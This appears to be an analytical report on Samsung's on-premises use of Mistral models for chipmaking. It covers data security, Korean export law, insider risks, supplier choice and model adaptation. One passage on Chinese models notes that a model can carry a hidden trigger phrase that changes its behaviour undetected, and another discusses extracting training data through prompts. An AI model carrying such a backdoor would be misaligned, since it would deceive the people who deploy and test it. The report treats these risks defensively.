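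For Mistral, an investment of €1 billion would be large, equal to a third of its largest funding round and more than its expected annual recurring revenue. Samsung will presumably also pay Mistral for models and services, which would make it a customer as well as a shareholder. If it paid €50 million a year, for example, that would be nearly 6 per cent of Mistral's recurring revenue. Investors who value Mistral by its sales would then be counting money from one of its own shareholders, and the same applies to what ASML pays. Outsiders would need to know how much of Mistral's revenue comes from shareholders to judge how much independent demand it has, and Mistral has not published that figure.

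## What does running the models on Samsung's own servers protect?

By running Mistral's models on its own servers, Samsung can use them on confidential data without sending that data to Mistral or a cloud company. 박 calls security the key to the partnership, because the DS division cannot easily use its design information, process conditions and yield figures with an outside AI. Running the models locally does much less to protect the data from people who already have access to Samsung's systems.

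### What a rival could learn

| Data | What they contain | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Circuits and layouts, including those of unreleased chips | What Samsung will sell next, and how its engineers solved particular circuit problems |
| Process recipes | The machine settings for each step | How to make a step work without months of trial wafers |
| Machine logs | Timed readings of temperature, pressure and gas flow, with alarms and repairs | The settings in actual use, how often machines stop, and roughly how much a fab produces |
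| Yield figures | The share of working chips, by product and production line | What each chip costs to make, and whether a new product is ready for mass production |
| Foundry customers' files | Other companies' designs, test results and order forecasts | The plans of companies that may compete with each other and with Samsung |

장 points out that a fab produces large amounts of yield data, recipes and machine logs that its owner cannot easily take outside. A log that records gas flow and temperature every second contains much of the recipe, though it may look harmless.

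Yield figures matter in price negotiations because a buyer who knew Samsung's yield could estimate how far it was able to lower its price. Suppose a wafer costs 10,000 dollars to process and holds 500 chips. Each working chip then costs 25 dollars at a yield of 80 per cent and 40 dollars at 50 per cent.

Engineers tune a recipe to a particular machine and to the layers already on the wafer, so a rival that stole one recipe would still have a lot to work out. A rival with the recipes, logs and test results for the same wafers could see which settings led to good chips. An AI system would need the same combined data to find the causes of faults, so it could become a more attractive target than any single database.

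### The ChatGPT leaks of 2023

In spring 2023, the DS division began allowing its staff to use ChatGPT. *Concerns turned into reality… As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Dissent, 2023), republished from the magazine Economist Korea, reports three leaks in less than 20 days.

One Samsung employee asked ChatGPT to fix an error in a program that downloads measurement data about the fab's equipment, and pasted in all the problematic source code, according to Proteus-Cyber's *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*. Another entered code for identifying yield and defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to improve it. A third uploaded the contents of a meeting to get minutes, according to Fox Business' *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident*.

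All three were trying to do their jobs faster. At the time, OpenAI could train later models on conversations in the consumer version of ChatGPT unless the user opted out. None of these accounts mentions Samsung's code appearing in an answer to another user. The known harm is that Samsung lost control of the material, which is less serious than a competitor obtaining it.

The division first limited each question to 1,024 bytes, or about 340 Korean characters in the common UTF-8 encoding. That is too short for most programs but long enough for a yield figure or the settings of one process step. Tom's Hardware reported that the division also planned a similar service of its own.

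In May 2023 Samsung temporarily banned outside AI chatbots. An internal memo warned that misuse could lead to dismissal (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*). By June the DS division was planning its own language model for searching internal knowledge, translating and summarising, according to *Samsung Electronics to adopt own AI amid ChatGPT security concerns* (Kim, 2023). Samsung later developed a family of models called Samsung Gauss for its employees.

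### Outside AI tools in 2026

Samsung no longer bans outside AI from its chip business, the DS division. *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'… Samsung, SK, LG* (Song, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the division was already using Anthropic's Claude and planned to add ChatGPT that month and Google's Gemini by the end of the year. The division got access to ChatGPT on 12 June, according to TechBriefly (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced access to ChatGPT Enterprise and the programming tool Codex for all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea.

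The DS division has not published rules on what its staff may enter into these tools. Samsung's consumer products division gives access only to employees who have completed security training, according to Digital Today, and continues to develop Gauss alongside the outside services. SK hynix plans to begin with work unrelated to the technologies that Korean law protects. *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini* (Song, 2026) reports that Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, expects chipmakers either to start with less sensitive work or to reduce the risk with encryption, access controls and private environments. The DS division probably limits its use of the tools in a similar way.

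OpenAI lists research and manufacturing among the areas in which Samsung will use its products, and offers data protection and access controls with the business version. Samsung may still need models on its own servers because a contract lets it penalize a supplier for misusing data but cannot physically prevent the misuse. Much of a chip division's work, such as writing emails or ordinary software, contains no recipes or yields, so Samsung can use outside tools for that and keep the on-premises models for the rest. 박 likewise expects the Mistral systems to extend AI to core chip work that security concerns had kept off limits.

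### South Korea's protection of national core technology

Samsung also has legal reasons to keep its data in-house. South Korea designates a technology as a "national core technology" if a leak abroad could harm national security or the economy, according to the legal publication asialaw. The main law, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, is meant to stop vital technology from reaching foreign countries or companies without the government's knowledge, according to a 2023 translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

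Before a revision in July 2024, the official list contained 75 technologies in 13 fields. In recent versions, the semiconductor entries have covered design and process technology for DRAM of the 30-nanometre class or finer, modern NAND flash, and foundry processes of the same class. The nanometre figure is a label for how fine the chip's pattern is. The entries have also covered image sensors with very small pixels and some kinds of advanced packaging. Samsung's current memory is much finer than 30 nanometres, so many of the recipes most useful to an AI system probably fall under the law.

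Under Article 11 of the Act, a company that developed a core technology with government research money needs the industry minister's approval before exporting it. If the company paid for the research itself, it must notify the minister beforehand, and the minister can stop an export that would seriously harm national security. A separate law from 2022 requires approval to export "national strategic technologies", which include DRAM of the 16-nanometre class or finer, regardless of who paid for the research. The law firm Shin & Kim compares these categories with a broader one, "advanced technology", and a single recipe can belong to more than one of them.

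Leaking core technology abroad carries a prison sentence of at least three years. The maximum fine is 6.5 billion won (about 4.8 million US dollars), up from 1.5 billion, according to Bloominglobal's *South Korea Moves to Strengthen Protection of National Core Technologies* (2025). The National Assembly passed the stricter rules in December 2024. The rules also raised the limit on punitive damages and let the authorities order a company to have its technology officially assessed, Chambers reports. A company found to hold core technology must register.

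The fine would hardly matter to Samsung, since it equals about six minutes of the company's memory sales in the third quarter of 2026. The prison sentence is a much greater threat to individual employees. In July 2024, the recommended sentence for a standard case of trade secret theft within Korea rose from between eight months and two years to between ten months and three years, according to Managing IP's *Safeguarding proprietary information in Korea*.

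The amended law took effect on 22 July 2025. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that someone intended a technology to be used abroad, only that the person knew it would be. The Asia Business Daily's *Police to Launch Intensive Crackdown on Overseas Technology Leakage Crimes* reports that introducing, brokering and enticing others into such leaks also became crimes. Police handled 27 cases of overseas leaks in 2024, the most so far, and eight more by June 2025, according to Financial News (2025).

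The new standard could affect cases like the 2023 incidents. An employee who pastes code into a chatbot to fix an error does not intend to help a foreign company. Knowledge is easier to prove than intent, but the employee may not know that the code contains core technology or that anyone abroad will use it.

### Could Mistral's work count as an export?

If Samsung's own staff install Mistral's weights and train them in Korea, no Korean technology goes to a foreign company. This is the clearest legal advantage of working on-premises. But the Korean press reports described joint development, which could give Mistral's engineers access to protected data.

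Article 11 covers the sale or transfer of core technology to foreign companies, so it matters who receives the technology as well as where it goes. If a Mistral engineer studied a recipe in Hwaseong, Samsung might have transferred the technology to a French company even though the file never left the building. Samsung could argue that an engineer who glimpses a few readings while repairing software has not received technology that Mistral could use. Korea's Foreign Trade Act, which controls technology with military uses, explicitly covers transfers to foreigners inside the country, but the industrial technology law is less explicit. Samsung would find a remote connection from Paris harder to defend, because the recipe would appear on a screen abroad.

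It is even less clear how the law treats trained weights. Suppose Samsung trains a model on its recipes and Mistral takes a copy to France. The weights are only numbers, so nobody can look up a recipe in them, but the right prompt can sometimes make the model reproduce part of its training data. The Act protects technical information needed to develop or make a product, which is broad enough to include a model that can repeat a recipe. Applying it to a model that has learned only the division's vocabulary would be much harder to justify.

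Samsung could test a model by prompting it for recipes that were in the training data. If the model produced them correctly, Samsung would have a strong case for treating the weights as core technology. If it didn't, that would be weaker evidence against doing so, because a different prompt might still produce the recipes.

The same problem could arise without Mistral. Samsung's foreign subsidiaries make NAND flash in Xi'an, China, and run fabs in Texas. Copying a model trained on Korean recipes to those sites might also be an export.

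A company can ask the industry ministry in advance whether a technology is on the list and whether a planned export raises a security concern. Neither Samsung nor Mistral has said whether Samsung asked. Four Korean laws overlap here, and the law firm Hwawoo advises companies to work out which apply to each kind of information before sharing it across borders. Hwawoo also reports that the National Intelligence Service will treat unauthorised disclosure of sensitive information as serious espionage. Samsung's safest course is therefore to keep the trained weights in Korea and assume that anything it shows a Mistral engineer could count as an export.

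### One question, step by step

Samsung has not described its system's design, but most on-premises assistants work roughly the same way. Suppose an engineer wants to know why more wafers from one etching machine have failed since Tuesday.

1. The engineer signs in on a computer in Samsung's internal network and types the question. The assistant's software checks which files this person may open.
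2. The software searches those files for the machine's logs, its recipe and the test results of the failed wafers.
3. It combines the question and the relevant extracts into one text, and sends this over the internal network to the server that runs the model.
4. The server's AI processors calculate the answer, and keep the text in memory while they work.
5. The software shows the answer with links to the files it used, and records the question, the files and the answer in an audit log.

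If Samsung ran the assistant on a supplier's cloud, the combined text, including extracts from the recipe and logs, would go to the supplier's computers. When the text stays on Samsung's own servers, the supplier cannot read it, train on it or give it to a court that demands its records, and hackers who break into the supplier cannot steal it. The assistant would also keep working if a foreign government cut off access to the supplier's service.

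Some information can still leave Samsung's servers. By default, vLLM, the program Mistral recommends for running its models, sends its developers anonymous statistics, such as the type of processor, but not the questions users ask. Samsung's administrators can switch this off, and a firewall that blocks all outgoing connections stops any other program from doing the same, but it doesn't stop someone from manually copying a log and attaching it to a request for technical support.

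### Employees and visiting engineers

Former employees of Samsung and SK hynix have taken technology to Chinese chipmakers, according to Song's article on the security dilemma. Keeping the model on Samsung's own servers does not prevent such leaks. An AI assistant could make them easier, because a dishonest employee could ask it for a summary instead of having to know which of thousands of documents matter.

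The main defence is to let the assistant search only files the user is allowed to open. This requires accurate access rights for every document and database, and someone must update them whenever an employee changes teams. Strict rights also make the assistant less useful; for example, an engineer who can see only the etching data will not find a fault that began in lithography.

AI agents need the same restriction. Otherwise, an employee could use an agent to read what they aren't allowed to read themselves. According to *AI에게 일 맡기는 삼성…15개 계열사 보안 인력 확보전* (서, 2026), Samsung companies were hiring AI security staff in June 2026 partly because of the risk that someone would misuse agents' access.

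Audit logs help to find a leak and may deter one, but they don't record an employee photographing the screen, and someone has to read them. If 10,000 engineers each ask 20 questions a day, the log grows by 200,000 entries a day. Software that marks one in a thousand as suspicious would leave 200 for people to check daily. The log also collects the division's most sensitive questions and answers in one place, so it needs strong protection too.

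Mistral's engineers would pose a different risk because they may later work for another chipmaker. Samsung can have them develop the software on invented data and let its own staff run it on the real data. This protects the recipes, but invented data rarely contain the odd faults that make a real fab difficult, and a Samsung employee has to relay every error message. Alternatively, Mistral's staff can work at Samsung on locked-down computers without internet access or USB ports. They would see the real problems but would lack their usual tools and most of their colleagues. Samsung would also need staff to supervise them, and the question of export would arise again.

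### Software updates

An on-premises system needs new model versions and security fixes, and each one brings outside code into the network. An attacker who tampered with an update could use it to copy data, damage files or change the assistant's answers. Weight files in some older formats can also contain hidden commands that run when a program loads them. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of them.

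Samsung can install updates offline. Its staff would download each one to a separate computer, check the supplier's digital signature, test the update on an isolated copy of the system and carry it into the internal network. The signature proves who released the file but not that it is safe. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in signed updates from the software company SolarWinds, and thousands of its customers installed them.

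Offline updates take staff time and extra hardware for testing. They also leave known weaknesses unfixed for longer, since Samsung may take days or weeks to install a fix that a cloud supplier installs for everyone in an hour. If the system has no internet connection, an outside attacker will find it harder to exploit such a weakness, but an employee still could.

### Keeping foundry customers apart

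A foundry customer's files are not automatically safe on Samsung's own network. A company that has Samsung manufacture the phone processors it designs competes with Samsung's System LSI Business, and perhaps with other foundry customers, so it needs assurance that its files will not reach those competitors.

Training one model on every customer's files could expose one customer's designs to another. An engineer working for customer B might ask how to fix a timing problem and receive a solution that the model had learned from customer A's design. The engineer and customer A might never notice. Access rights would not prevent this, because they apply to files and nobody can attach them to particular facts inside the model's weights.

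Samsung can avoid exposing one customer's designs to another by leaving customers' files out of the training data and keeping them in separate document stores. The assistant would then search only the store for the customer whose project the engineer is working on. The software must also clear earlier conversations from its memory when the engineer switches projects. If a customer leaves, Samsung can delete its store, whereas reliably removing one customer's data from trained weights may require retraining the model. The drawback is that the model does not learn from customers' designs, and the assistant cannot apply a lesson from one project to the next unless an engineer first removes the confidential details.

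A customer with a large amount of work might want a model trained on its own files. Separate models keep customers' data apart more reliably than a shared one, but they are expensive to run. A model with 100 billion weights needs at least three H100 processors to hold it. Ten such models would need 30, plus more for the calculations, and Samsung would have to test and update each model. Adding a small set of weights for each customer to one shared model would need far less hardware, but the software must never load one customer's set for another.

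The separation will be harder to maintain if Samsung carries out its plan to connect customers and partners to its AI systems, because it would have to give them access to a network protected mainly by keeping outsiders out.

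## Why did Samsung choose Mistral rather than another supplier?

Samsung has not published how it compared suppliers or which others it considered. In its announcement, Samsung mentions security, flexibility and "total control over its mission-critical technologies". These are reasons to run a model in-house, but other developers also publish weights that Samsung could have installed. The more specific reasons for choosing Mistral come from the Korean press, mainly 장, or from comparing the alternatives.

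| Possible reason | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Security and control on Samsung's own servers | Stated by Samsung |
| Mistral's expertise in electronics and semiconductors | Stated by Mistral |
| Open weights that Samsung can adapt | Reported by 장 |
| Mistral's experience with ASML | Reported by 장 |
| Little direct competition with Samsung | Reported by 장 |
| A chance to improve the skills of Samsung's own AI staff | Suggested by an unnamed industry official whom 장 quotes |
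| Protection if a government cuts off access to a model | Inferred; Mistral's finance chief makes this argument about Europe |
| Protection from rising software fees | Inferred |

### The alternatives in late 2026

| Supplier | General capability | Weights | Freedom to customise | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung (Gauss) | Probably well behind the leaders | Samsung owns them | Complete | Samsung must pay for all the research itself |
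| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | The strongest | Closed for the best models | Whatever the supplier allows | Supplier keeps control; US government can limit access |
| Korean developers | Behind the best American and Chinese models | Some published | Depends on the licence | Some belong to Samsung's rivals |
| Chinese developers | The strongest open-weight models | Many published | Broad | Security concerns, politics and Korean technology law |
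| Mistral | Behind the best American and Chinese models | Many published | Broad, with paid help | Weaker models and a smaller company |

### Samsung's own models

Samsung introduced its own AI model, Gauss, in 2023. ANI reported that Samsung's AI models already run on more than 400 million consumer devices and that the company planned to bring them into its factories too. In November 2026 the Chinese site Sina relayed a report that a test version of Samsung's phone software refers to a model called Gauss 4 E2B. "2B" probably means about two billion weights, which would suit a phone. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion, according to Techzine. Samsung may have larger versions of Gauss for its own staff.

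A lack of computing power probably did not stop Samsung from developing a large model alone. NVIDIA (2025) announced that Samsung was building an "AI factory", a large computing installation, with 50,000 Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). Mistral's data centre near Paris was due to have 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips. Even if each chip counts as two GPUs, as Techzine describes it, Samsung would have nearly twice as many GPUs. However, Samsung also needs its GPUs for other work, such as lithography calculations and simulations.

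Samsung more likely lacked people who had trained large language models, or did not want to spend years catching up. The DS division has its own AI Center, whose head, Yong Ho Song, spoke about AI in chip design and manufacturing at a Samsung forum in September 2025 (Samsung, 2025). But experience with AI for chipmaking differs from experience training a model with several hundred billion weights. The industry official whom 장 quotes expects Samsung to use the partnership to improve its own engineers' skills and bring the technology in-house.

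Samsung is still developing its own AI tools. In November 2026 it introduced Defect Agent, which analyses photographs of tiny particles and defects on wafers and suggests causes and remedies, according to *삼성전자, 반도체 미세결함 검사에 자체개발 AI 도입* (Herald Business, 2026). *Samsung weighs in-house AI as foreign software fees surge* (Lee, 2026) reported that Samsung was also considering replacing one of the DS division's main yield analysis tools with in-house AI that month. These projects could either use Mistral's technology or compete with it, since a company can build such tools around someone else's language model.

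Rising fees may also have made open weights more attractive. A supplier can raise the price of a program that a factory cannot easily replace. If Samsung has a permanent licence to a model's weights, it can refuse a more expensive new version and keep using the old one.

### American models

Samsung has no general objection to American AI. In April and May 2026, its consumer products division tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with 2,500 employees and surveyed their preferences, Digital Today reported. *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) described the introduction of all three as a move beyond relying only on in-house models. In the chip business, Samsung's System LSI Business has started using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for semiconductor work, according to *Samsung's chip division is using Claude AI to speed up development*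 (Shaik, 2026).

Samsung also does business with the companies behind these models. OpenAI says it is working with Samsung on next-generation chips, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Wanting to avoid American suppliers therefore cannot explain why Samsung chose Mistral.

The main obstacle to choosing OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is that they do not publish the weights of their best models. A customer can write instructions for such a model, connect it to documents and sometimes pay the supplier to fine-tune it, but does not get a copy to change freely. Google does offer Gemini on hardware at a customer's site, even without an internet connection. That could keep Samsung's data inside its buildings, but Google would still control the model.

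American companies also offer some smaller models as free downloads, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. Samsung could fine-tune these without an agreement like the one with Mistral, but they are less capable than the companies' flagship models and do not come with engineers to help adapt them.

### Korean models and the end of the Naver project

A Korean supplier would make it easier to comply with the rules on exporting core technology and would probably offer good support for the Korean language. But some of the main Korean developers have ties to Samsung's rivals. LG, which develops the EXAONE models, competes with Samsung in televisions and home appliances. SK Telecom belongs to the same group as SK hynix, Samsung's rival in memory chips, so Samsung is unlikely to want its engineers to discuss yield problems with SK Telecom.

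장 writes that Samsung seems to have preferred Mistral to a Korean AI company partly because Mistral competes with it less directly. 장 gives the example of Samsung's failed chip project with Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X language models. The two companies were developing Mach, an inference accelerator (a chip that runs trained AI models), but ended the collaboration in 2024. 장 reports that they had disagreed about how competitive the mass-produced chip would be and how widely to sell it.

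Such disagreements are common when a customer and a manufacturer develop a chip together. The customer may mainly want a cheap chip for its own data centres, while the manufacturer has to sell enough of them to recover its costs. The customer also loses some of the advantage it helped create if its rivals can buy the same chip.

The Naver project is only weak evidence about why Samsung chose Mistral. Samsung and Naver were making a product to sell, while Samsung mainly wants Mistral's models for its own engineers. Naver and Upstage, a Korean start-up that develops language models, don't make memory chips or phones either. A bad experience with the Naver project might explain why Samsung passed over Naver, but not why it passed over Upstage. Samsung and Mistral could also have a similar dispute over which chipmakers may buy their semiconductor AI if they later sell it to other companies.

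### Chinese open-weight models

Samsung would probably have chosen a Chinese model if it had wanted only the most capable one it could download. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, publish many of their models under licences that let companies use and modify them.

Security concerns about Chinese AI often involve data going to China. In early 2025, several South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek's chatbot over concerns about how it handled users' information. That problem does not arise when a company runs the model on its own isolated server. However, a developer can still train a model to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase, and ordinary tests may not reveal this. Models from Mistral or an American company could carry the same risk, but Samsung may trust those suppliers more.

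Samsung faces other obstacles to using a Chinese model. Chinese memory makers are trying to catch up with it, and former employees have already taken its technology to Chinese companies. American customers might object to a Chinese model handling their chip designs. If Samsung needed help with fine-tuning, it would be very difficult to let engineers from a Chinese company see recipes that South Korean law protects. Samsung could avoid this last problem by doing all the work itself, but it would lose one of the main benefits of having a partner.

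### What Mistral offers

장 considers open weights and "sovereign" AI major influences on Samsung's decision, because they let a chipmaker adapt a model without sending its data outside the company.

Mistral combines this freedom with paid help, selling customisation both as a service and through Forge. American developers also help customers customise models, but usually not a flagship model whose weights the customer can keep. Chinese developers publish such weights, but Samsung could not easily let their engineers into its fabs. Mistral is unusual in offering both the weights and the help from a country with close political ties to South Korea.

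Mistral had also worked with ASML on lithography software and machine diagnostics. 장 calls this attractive to Samsung because Mistral already has experience in the semiconductor industry, even though it does not specialize in it. The experience is relevant because Samsung uses ASML's machines. But a fab has to understand how hundreds of different machines affect the same wafer, which goes beyond an equipment maker's detailed knowledge of its own machines. Mistral's engineers will therefore have to learn much of Samsung's work from the beginning.

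Mistral's relationship with ASML could also make Samsung cautious. ASML supplies Samsung's competitors, including TSMC and SK hynix, and probably owns a larger share of Mistral than Samsung does. Samsung will want assurance that Mistral does not pass on what it learns in a Samsung fab, even as general advice. However, Mistral does not make chips, phones or televisions, so none of its own products would benefit directly from Samsung's secrets.

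### The American access limits of June 2026

Relying on a foreign supplier's cloud can be risky even when the supplier wants to keep serving its customers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models continued to work.

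The US government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic replied that the demonstration revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It called the order to suspend access a misunderstanding but complied.

The order was legally unusual. The US Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export, although three of its advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 had said remote access to cloud software was not. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for requiring a licence on these grounds for every foreign person. The order therefore covered users in allied countries such as South Korea and France as well as in China. An American customer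 with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the limits on Mythos 5, but not from those on Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on protocols for future models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the department can reimpose the limits if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request.

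The order came at an awkward time for Samsung. TechBriefly reported that its consumer products division opened access to Claude on 12 June. The DS division was already using it. Anthropic received the order early the next morning, Seoul time. Samsung has not said whether its employees used either model. Any who did would have lost access for about 19 days but could have switched to an older Claude model.

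An engineer who uses AI to write emails or code can probably manage with an older model for that long, but a fab that has tested a procedure with one version of a model may have to repeat the tests before using another. With its own copy of the weights, Samsung could have kept its procedures running throughout the suspension.

Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's finance chief, made a similar argument after the Series D. Without naming Anthropic, he told Landauro and Howcroft that politics had already affected access to AI and that customers should protect their supply chains.

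The American order cannot have started Samsung's relationship with Mistral, because Mensch had already visited the DS division in April. It also did not drive Samsung away from American suppliers, since OpenAI announced its large agreement with Samsung on 21 June, while the limits were still in force. The order may have given Samsung more reason to want a model that nobody outside the company can switch off, but Samsung appears to see such a model as a supplement to American services.

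### How independent is Mistral?

Mistral promises that customers are "never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability", but it depends on American companies itself for money, hardware and business. American investors in its Series D include PSG Equity, which co-led the round, and the venture capital firms a16z, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, as well as Salesforce Ventures and Nvidia.

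These shareholders do not give the US government direct control over Mistral. A small investor cannot normally order a company to stop serving a customer, and American shareholders alone do not make a French company's products subject to American export law. A takeover by an American company would be a greater threat to Mistral's independence, because the buyer could close future models or change their licences. However, the French government can block foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies.

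Mistral's dependence on Nvidia is more serious. Without Nvidia's chips, it could not easily train new models or expand its data centres. The US government can restrict exports of those chips and has considered controls on the models that companies train with them. A rule from January 2025 covered the weights of some advanced models, including some trained abroad on American chips, but did not cover published weights. Mayer Brown notes that the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. A similar rule in future could affect a model that Mistral delivers privately to Samsung more than one that anyone can download.

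Samsung would still depend on Nvidia if it switched to another model supplier, because its own AI factory uses Nvidia processors. But Samsung already has those processors in its buildings. A ban on new exports would make it harder to replace them or add more, but would not immediately stop them from working.

In July 2026, Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European infrastructure. That is a large sum compared with Mistral's sales, so Microsoft could become one of its most important sources of money. Microsoft might gain influence over which data centres Mistral builds first and how much capacity Mistral keeps for its own research. If Microsoft withdrew, Mistral might have to delay new models or find another customer for the capacity.

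None of these companies could use such influence to switch off a model that already runs on Samsung's servers, but they could delay or weaken Mistral's later models. Mistral's promise of independence is therefore much stronger for the models Samsung already has than for future ones.

### How far behind are Mistral's models?

Mistral trails the leading American developers and the best Chinese open-weight models. When Mistral Large 3 came out in December 2025, it ranked sixth among open-weight models on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers to the same question without knowing which model wrote which. That ranking excluded the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

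Large 3 has probably fallen further behind since then. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6. In September, Mistral's website listed Medium 3.5 and Small 4 among its latest models, but no new version of Large. Samsung may receive a newer model than the public can download, although neither company has announced one.

A weaker model could be a poor choice for difficult engineering work, especially if Samsung wants AI agents that carry out many steps by themselves. A difference in accuracy that hardly matters in a short answer can make an agent much less reliable over many steps. For example, if an agent needs 20 correct steps to find the cause of a fault and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the task about 82 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step, it succeeds only about 54 per cent of the time.

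Defenders of Samsung's choice can reply that access to private data matters more than general ability. If a machine starts ruining wafers, even the best model can only list common causes unless it has access to the machine's logs. A weaker model with the logs might detect that the gas flow changed shortly before the problem began. Public rankings do not measure this kind of work, and a model that does well at mathematics may have no advantage in reading Samsung's fault codes.

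This is a good argument for choosing Mistral over a closed American model that Samsung cannot trust with its recipes, but not over a stronger Chinese model, which Samsung could also run on its own servers and train on the same data. Samsung's reasons for preferring Mistral to Chinese developers have to be trust, law, customers' concerns and the help Mistral's engineers can provide. Samsung would have to judge whether these advantages are worth the loss in capability.

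Samsung could measure part of that loss by giving several models the same documents and the same past faults, whose causes its engineers already know. If Mistral's model found nearly as many causes as the best alternative, the public rankings would matter little for this work. If it found far fewer, Samsung could use the adapted model only for simpler tasks or switch to another model.

Changing models would waste only some of the work. Samsung could reuse its cleaned data, its test questions and the software that connects the model to its databases. But it would have to repeat the fine-tuning, because changes to one model's weights do not generally work in a model with a different structure.

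## How is a general language model adapted to chipmaking?

Engineers can adapt a general model by training it further on a company's own material, giving it the relevant documents with each question, or connecting it to the programs they use. Most published projects combine these methods.

### Which Mistral Large?

Samsung referred to Mistral Large without giving a version number. The newest publicly available version in September 2026 was Mistral Large 3, released on 2 December 2025. Mistral's register of the Large 3 family lists only versions released that day.

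Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October, four weeks after the Samsung deal, and released the weights on 29 October. Mistral (2025) now marks Large 3 as deprecated and recommends Large 4 for new projects. Samsung may therefore have switched models between planning its first trials and starting them.

Both versions are mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary network uses every weight to process every token (a word or word fragment). In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain a group of smaller networks, called experts. A small router network in each of these layers scores the experts for the current token, and only the highest-scoring ones process it. ApX, a reference site for AI models, lists 128 experts for Large 3, of which four process each token along with one that is always active. The router learns its own way of dividing tokens among the experts during training, so the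 experts do not correspond to subjects such as chemistry or lithography.

Large 3 has 675 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them, about 6 per cent, for each token, according to Mistral (2025). It therefore needs about as much calculation per token as an ordinary model with 41 billion weights, but it needs memory for all 675 billion because the next token may go to any of the experts.

At one byte per weight, Large 3 needs 675 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 processor has 141 gigabytes, so five could hold the weights, but with only 30 gigabytes left for the intermediate results that the server stores for every open conversation. Eight H200s, the usual number in one server, leave about 450 gigabytes.

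| Model and format | Memory for the weights | Suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Large 3, one byte per weight | 675 GB | One server with H200 or B200 processors |
| Large 3, half a byte per weight | About 340 GB, plus some scaling data | One server with H100 or A100 processors |
| Large 4, one byte per weight | About 1,050 GB | Eight B300 processors |
| Large 4, half a byte per weight | About 525 GB, plus some scaling data | Four B200 or B300 processors |

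Mistral's description of Large 3 lists the hardware for that model. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, lists the eight B300s for Large 4. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) lists the four processors for the compressed version. Storing each weight in half a byte requires rounding it, which can make the answers slightly worse.

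Mistral says Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It can take in a million tokens at once, compared with 256,000 for Large 3, so an engineer could include far more of a machine's history with a question. It scored 26 points on a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored 32 and the best closed models scored nearly 60. It did better at programming, where it narrowly led the open-weight models on two tests.

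Large 3 is released under Apache 2.0, while Large 4 has Mistral's own licence, which KIberblick describes as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. Mistral's licence lets companies run, alter and retrain Large 4 for internal use, but they need a separate agreement to sell hosted access to it. This could affect Samsung's plan to link foundry customers to its AI systems, because letting those customers query the model might count as hosted access. Samsung's contract with Mistral may already allow such use.

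### ChipNeMo, an early example

Nvidia was one of the first chip companies to publish a full account of adapting a language model to its own work. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company adapted Llama 2, Meta's family of open-weight models. The largest adapted model had 70 billion weights.

They continued the model's original training on Nvidia's design files, program code and documentation, mixed with some public text. *ChipAlign* (2024), a later paper on chip-design models, puts the amount at 24 billion tokens. The added training took 20,500 processor-hours on Nvidia's A100s, or about a week on the 128 processors the team used. Meta had needed 1.72 million processor-hours to train the original model, 84 times as many. The team then trained ChipNeMo to answer questions and follow instructions, and built a search system to supply it with documents.

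Nvidia's engineers tested ChipNeMo on three kinds of work:

- **Answering questions.** On 88 questions about Nvidia's designs and internal procedures, human graders gave ChipNeMo about 6 points out of 7. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading general model, even when both received the same kind of retrieved documents.
- **Writing scripts.** ChipNeMo got more than 70 per cent of simple scripts for chip-design software right, when one correct script in five attempts counted as a success. GPT-4 scored close to zero on a program that Nvidia had written for its own use.
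- **Summarising bug reports.** GPT-4 did better on all 30 reports taken together, both at summarising them and at suggesting who should fix the problem.

GPT-4 had never seen the commands of Nvidia's private program, so its low score was due more to missing information than to a lack of ability. Bug reports contain most of the facts needed to summarize them, which is probably why the stronger general model did better on that task. A chipmaker can expect adaptation to help most when the answer depends on something only its own staff know.

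### Preparing documents and logs

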